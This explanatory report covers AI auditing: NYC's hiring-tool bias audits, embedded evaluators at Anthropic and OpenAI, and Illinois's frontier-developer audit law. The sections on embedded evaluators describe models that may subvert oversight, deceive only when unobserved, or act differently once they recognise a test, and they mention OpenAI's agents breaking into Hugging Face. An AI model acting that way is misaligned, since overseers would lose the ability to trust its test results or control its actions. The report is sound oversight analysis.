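| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.70 |
| Asian applicants | 400 | 168 | 42% | 1.00 |
| White applicants | 800 | 288 | 36% | 0.86 |
| Black applicants | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.67 |

The women's ratio is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.70. Asian applicants have the highest rate of the three racial groups, so the auditor compares the other two with them.

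The auditor must repeat the calculation for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal a disparity that doesn't appear in the separate figures. For example, a tool might shortlist 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do white and Black applicants, but white women and Black men each have an impact ratio of 0.67.

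US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum. In one of the department's worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a "culture fit" score. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be violating other discrimination laws.

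### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio compares groups and doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that shortlisted people at random would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1.00 in a large sample. The hiring tool's 0.70 might reflect a real difference in relevant experience, or the tool might be penalising career breaks that have no bearing on the job. To find out, the auditor would have to compare the tool's scores with people's later performance at work, which the rule doesn't require.

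The ratio is unstable for small groups. In another of the department's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, although the employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate.

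Many applicants also don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much this could change the results. Suppose another 250 of the hospital group's applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 140 out of 750, and their ratio would fall to 0.47. If all were women whom the tool shortlisted, the ratio would be 1.30.

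Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely because it requires the missing applicants to belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure was 28%.

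An employer can publish an audit based on pooled data from other users of the same tool if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so those audits did not measure how the tool treats real people.

### Few audits, and no way to count violations

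For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. They took a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

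The study found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, with 11 employers publishing both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might also have posted the audit where the students didn't look, or withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, so the study could count only the employers that had complied.

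The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues, who ran a companion study, that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If so, the public sees mainly the favourable audits.

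Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. The later sample was also much larger, but it included audits from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the review's method. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

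The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), operators misdirected 75% of the calls about hiring tools, and those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

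The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed problems in documents it had, but it does not cover employers that published no audit.

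The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included handling complaints better, checking whether companies renew their audits each year, and consulting the city's technology office. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations in other ways, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The improvements will therefore help mostly with employers that publish an audit or attract a complaint.

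### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. His first priorities were hidden fees, subscriptions and the treatment of gig workers, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that by October he was presenting an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

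The department now has more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

None of this has yet visibly changed how the city enforces Local Law 144. As of early December 2026, no fine under the law seems to be public, and the audit requirements are the same as in 2023.

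### Why the law has worked poorly

The main weakness is that employers decide whether the law applies to them. An employer with a poor result has good reason to decide that it doesn't, or not to publish the result. Publishing a ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and Wright and colleagues point out that such a case can cost far more than the city's fines. The law offers no safe harbour to employers that publish.

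Relying on complaints makes this worse. The notice is often the only way applicants learn that an employer uses a tool, so an employer that sends no notice is also unlikely to face a complaint. Even an applicant who suspects that an employer uses a tool can't see how much weight the employer gives its score.

Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, since the department defended its approach by citing a lack of resources, not authority. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to Local Law 144, the department could ask a sample of large employers which tools they use and how they weigh the scores. It could then produce the first real estimate of how many are breaking the law.

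The lack of accreditation has hurt the quality of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the numbers in the same table. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the formula set by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Some of these cases arose because auditors interpreted the comparison group differently. An accreditation body could have required auditors to use one method and checked samples of their work. A member of the public commenting on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* argued that the city should regulate auditors too. California, by contrast, has chosen to have the state approve auditors but not to require anyone to hire one.

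But accreditation would not affect employers that never hire an auditor. A broader definition would probably help more. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Under that definition, the hospital group could not escape the law by changing its weights. Wright and colleagues also suggest requiring employers to file their audits in a central public repository.

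Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed, which vendors often hold, and that the rules let unscrupulous firms pick favourable data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the law's choice of metrics and its coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met at the audit firm Eticas. The required audit covers only sex and race, so the published ratios could be perfect even if a tool rejected every applicant over 50 or with a disability.

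Employers, auditors and civil-rights groups also disagreed about the law's scope while the department was writing the rules. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had helped shape the definition of a covered tool. Some employers remained unsure or cautious afterwards, and one published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The law may still have done some good. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. The employer that stopped using such tools in New York is some evidence of this, but applicants there aren't necessarily treated more fairly now, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who replaced the software.

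A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from Local Law 144 but does not require an audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers will have to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the court may consider evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias. New York's law gives employers no such incentive to test, but applicants in Connecticut may never see the test results unless they go to court.

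## Voluntary outside evaluation at frontier AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, with access to internal tools and records. Both had already promised some outside testing by signing the EU's Code of Practice, but no law required them to go this far. Illinois, by contrast, has made annual audits of frontier developers mandatory.

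After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

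Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Under the arrangement, METR sees this information and publishes its conclusions.

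Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and in its workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. METR's staff get roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

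Anthropic compares this to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is imperfect because those examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't dismiss them.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

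For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The study may have run under a separate agreement. Readers can see that Anthropic withheld evidence, but they can't check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

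Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and at least some have weaker rights. Anthropic acknowledges that it approves reports from its newer evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). It also pays Accenture, though Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

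### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors, each with a specific task.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR study its monitoring systems.

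Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts by models to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control, both in training and tests and in OpenAI's everyday use of its models. They will then check whether the models' written reasoning would reveal such attempts.

Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. It gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff members involved.

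Goodfire will study models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. If so, the work is closer to a first-party assessment than to an outside one.

The published terms allow a fairly direct comparison of three of these arrangements:

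| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Attempts by models to subvert oversight | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
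| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about internal-only models |

All three evaluators may say publicly how redactions affected their work. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People with some authority over the company would therefore learn of a serious problem in an internal model, even if the public did not.

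OpenAI can also delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Its November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense if the report explains how to get past a safeguard that OpenAI hasn't yet repaired. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing it would not help an attacker.

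These terms came out of a dispute over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have stopped a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

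A third person told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk. For instance, details of how OpenAI trained a model could be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether training rewarded deception.

### Talking to employees

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the company's pilots fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

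OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they learn informally.

Interviews matter because an evaluator can only request records it knows about. An engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week, which the evaluator would not have thought to ask about. The approval rule makes these conversations less likely because the employee would have to accept that the company will know about them.

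A dispute in October may have made employees even more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but an employee who believes Korbak's account has a strong reason to say little to METR, even if the account is wrong.

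### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer a way to judge how much confidence such reviews deserve. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a chatbot through its public interface wouldn't count. The audit should also cover the company's computing hardware and governance, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

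Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, describe how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
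- **AAL-3** would go further in the same direction, with the auditor directly verifying more claims across the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. That isn't feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 METR review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It could test Anthropic's reasoning against this material, but still depended largely on what the company chose to supply.

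METR's new access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because the team can search for evidence itself and examine more of the company's practices. OpenAI's pilots are harder to classify because they offer deeper access than most earlier evaluations, but their assignments are too narrow to assess the whole company. None of these arrangements could rule out deception, since the evaluators work largely with systems and records that the company controls.

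Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment in December 2025 and found it lacking in most respects. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and they depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Confidential contracts set the terms of their work. They tested models at a single point in time and paid little attention to how the company managed risk. When companies reported the results, they often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names.

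The embedded programmes improve access and disclose more of the terms. They do much less about dependence on goodwill.

Many of the paper's authors have a stake in more auditing. Miles Brundage and four co-authors work for AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Others work for the testing company UL Solutions or for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the assessors OpenAI later chose. The paper notes that authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. These ties are a reason for caution about the recommendation that private auditors should do most audits under government oversight. The paper argues that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, but some of its authors' employers would benefit if governments accepted that argument. The ties cast little doubt on the description of current practice, which evaluators know at first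 hand.

### The research on AI audits

For a wider scoping review of the field, Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases in November 2024 for documents that used a term such as "machine learning" close to "audit". They found 4,182 results and added 77 from their own collection. After they removed duplicates and retracted papers, two reviewers voted on each remaining document, and three discussed any disagreement. This left 58 documents on how AI components fit together.

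The proposals in this group took more than 28 forms, from scorecards to simulations. Only 29% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, while 35% dealt with health care.

These results are limited evidence of current practice because the search ended almost two years before the embedded programmes began. The search also excluded ISO standards, so the results can't show how accredited certifiers work. They do lend some support to OpenAI's statement that embedded evaluators have no agreed standard to follow. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers compare evaluators' independence, but AEF-1 doesn't specify how safe a model must be.

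### What a test result can support

Tests of frontier models give firmer evidence of danger than of safety. An evaluator can show that a model is able to write a working recipe for a dangerous pathogen by getting it to write one, but if the evaluator fails, a more skilled or patient person might still succeed.

An evaluation can miss rare failures even if it includes many tests. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen, and the model refuses them all. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in 10,000 would pass this test about 90% of the time.

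Setting the formula equal to 5% gives p as roughly 3/n. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the model answers fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such requests. If users sent a million of them, the model could still give up to about 3,000 harmful answers.

The calculation also assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests. People who want to misuse a model rephrase their questions until something works, so its worst behaviour matters more than its average. An average is a reasonable measure of how often the hiring tool shortlists women, but one good answer about a pathogen may be enough for someone to cause harm.

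A test can also become too easy to be useful. By February 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the results no longer showed whether the models could automate research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded that this evidence didn't adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and promised another review if the revisions affected METR's opinion.

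A developer may also change the model after the test by retraining it, connecting it to new tools or loosening a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, but it covers a management system, for which a long term is less of a problem than it would be for a model.

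A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model that deceives users only when it thinks nobody is checking could pass every honesty test.

Putting evaluators inside the company is useful because they can study models during work that a model has less reason to treat as a test, although it might still suspect one. Apollo's team will look for signs of subversion during OpenAI's everyday use of its models, and METR will examine records from a training run. Monitoring also has limits, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

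Some failures don't come from the model alone. Aircraft auditors test for a fault at the level where it can arise, so they test the whole system for faults in how its parts work together. AI research does this much less often. Davis and colleagues cite a study in which 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Even a sound test of a model's hacking skills wouldn't reveal that its test environment had an unguarded route to the internet.

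A certifier could defend a narrow claim about a frontier model, such as that a named version with stated safeguards showed no failures of a certain kind under a stated amount of testing. Certifying the model simply as safe would go well beyond the evidence.

### Fast access on the company's terms

Voluntary access has come quickly. OpenAI announced its agreements about nine weeks after Altman's pledge, and METR's study of Anthropic appeared three weeks after the company announced the new access. The European Commission can demand comparable access by law but doesn't appear to have evaluated a model yet. METR's study also reached people outside the field. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and led some people to call for new regulation.

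In a voluntary evaluation, the company chooses the evaluator and sets the questions, and it can decline to take part. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

A company can also agree to a review and then restrict it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. Readers might mistake that outcome for a finding of no problem, and Apollo's right to explain the limits matters mostly because it lets Apollo make the difference clear.

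Even unpaid evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism if they hope to be invited back. METR's experience is somewhat reassuring, since Anthropic gave it deeper access after the critical review of the February report. However, METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened a profitable release.

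Transluce's agreement leaves much to OpenAI's discretion. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to executives and the board's safety committee, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. If OpenAI withdrew, Transluce could tell the public but could not require the assessment to go ahead.

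## Illinois: compulsory annual audits of frontier developers

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit duty as a significant step beyond similar laws in California and New York. A developer will choose its auditor, but it can't decline the audit or narrow what the auditor must report on.

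### Earlier laws and abandoned audit clauses

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both date from 2025, and New York amended its law in 2026. Both require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, issue a transparency report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents. Neither requires an outside audit. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none were involved.

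The attorney general of either state can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but someone has to discover the breach first, perhaps through an employee's report or an accident. The law firm Akerman notes that neither law has a clear way to verify that companies follow their published plans.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it targeted models by their size instead of how people use them. Much of the Illinois clause resembles SB 1047's audit clause, including the assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. But SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable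 risk of causing one, so an auditor checking compliance would have had to consider whether the safeguards were good enough.

An early draft of California's SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit clause, after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) confirms that neither state's law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit.

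### Who must hire an auditor, and whom they may hire

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue would therefore be exempt.

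A company that first qualifies after the start date gets 90 days before the duty applies. The Act's requirement to publish a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. The companies do already publish frameworks for California and New York. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

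The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring specialists. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, expects the Big Four accounting firms to be able to do the work. Nobody has to approve the auditor beforehand, so in practice the developer judges whether its auditor is competent.

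Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. A developer therefore couldn't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it could hire a different firm the year after a critical report. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve or expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. A firm that helped write a framework would have trouble calling its audit of that framework independent, but ISO/IEC 42006 bans such consulting outright.

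The ban on financial interests also refers only to the auditing firm. If one of its employees owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose the conflict, but the Act doesn't explicitly bar that person from working on the audit.

### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security measures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, it can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying.

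The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct access to models. An auditor could argue that access to a model, or an engineer's explanation of a missing test record, is reasonably necessary, but the word "materials" suggests documents. METR's current arrangement at Anthropic exceeds this minimum by letting its team talk to employees.

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend ways to ensure compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and name the people involved. The lead auditor signs the report.

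The developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The audit clause changed in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) dates Senator Mary Edly-Allen's first version to 11 May. That version, in Illinois General Assembly records, set no rules on the auditor's competence or financial interests, and audits would have begun in 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which she filed on 19 May, added those rules but delayed the audits by a year. The first version also required the auditor to list "any identified instances of noncompliance", but the amendment required only material deviations, so an auditor can now leave out small lapses.

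The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 without amendment. The engrossed text that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate vote matches the enrolled text that Pritzker signed in its audit, redaction, federal-equivalence and penalty provisions. Both texts exempt employee reports "under Section 30", which appears to be an error because the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

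### No agreed way to audit a frontier developer

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the Act doesn't define. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover how to plan an audit, gather enough evidence and document it. They don't cover how to check that a company properly tested a model for hacking skills, and no profession has agreed on rules that do. The Act gives no state agency the power to write such rules.

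Accountants' attestation standards, which cover reports on subjects other than financial statements, such as whether a company has met specified requirements, are probably a better fit. They require criteria that different auditors can apply consistently, so a promise to add safeguards "as appropriate" might not be precise enough. An accounting firm could insist that the developer clarify such promises before the audit begins, which would make the framework easier to enforce.

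The limits on note-taking could cause difficulties under either set of standards, because accountants have to document their work in enough detail for an experienced colleague to follow it. The auditor could keep its working papers at the developer's offices, but the developer would then control much of the evidence for the audit's conclusions.

The Act also doesn't specify how deeply the auditor must investigate. An audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels might satisfy it, as might a much more thorough one. Readers will have to tell them apart from the audit report's description of its methods.

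The NYU centre considers audit methods in this field immature. The late start gives evaluators about a year and a half from the bill's passage, by MultiState's count, to improve them. Unless they agree on a common method by then, each developer will in effect choose a method when it chooses an auditor.

### How a weak framework can pass

The Act requires developers to describe in a framework how they approach ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Act as a shift from documenting how companies manage AI risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended, though each company decides what its processes are intended to do.

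Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can break into a simulated corporate network. If the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts, a safety committee must approve extra safeguards before release. The next model succeeds in 45% of attempts. The developer records the result, publishes a summary and releases the model without extra safeguards.

The auditor finds a defined threshold, a completed test and a decision that followed the framework, and reports that the developer has substantially complied. But a criminal can try again after failing. If each attempt independently has a 45% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.55^5, or about 95%. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to consider this problem, though someone assessing the framework's adequacy would probably object to a threshold that ignores repeated attempts.

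A more careful competitor might set its threshold at 10% and then rush out a model that scored 12% without the committee's approval. Its auditor would have to report a material deviation, and the state could fine the competitor for breaking its own framework. The company with the more dangerous model would get the better report, and the competitor's lawyers might well advise it to raise its threshold the next year.

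The Act makes it harder for a developer to weaken its framework quietly, because it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. The audit also covers the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the first company announced that its model could not carry out a serious cyberattack, although its own staff had calculated the 95% figure, the auditor ought to report the statement as a violation. A more modest claim, made reasonably and in good faith, would be lawful even if it proved wrong.

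The review of internal controls helps somewhat more. The auditor must assess whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out its commitments and given them enough power to do it. In the example, the auditor could examine who chose the 50% threshold, whether the committee received the full test results and whether the head of sales could overrule it. A report might show that the committee had never delayed a release and had no authority to delay one. That would matter to investors and legislators even if the company had kept every promise.

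However, good controls only make a company more likely to follow its framework. A powerful, well-informed committee could apply the 50% threshold perfectly even if the threshold itself were badly chosen. The auditor is free to criticise the threshold, but the Act requires recommendations only on compliance, so a cautious auditor would probably not mention it.

### What the state can see and punish

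The auditor will know much more than the state does:

| Document | Auditor | State | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Unredacted | Published version | Published version |
| Audit report | Writes it | Redacted copy | Redacted copy and summary |
| Summaries of risks from internal use of models | If reasonably necessary | Yes, normally every three months | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | If reasonably necessary | Yes, normally within 72 hours | Anonymised totals |

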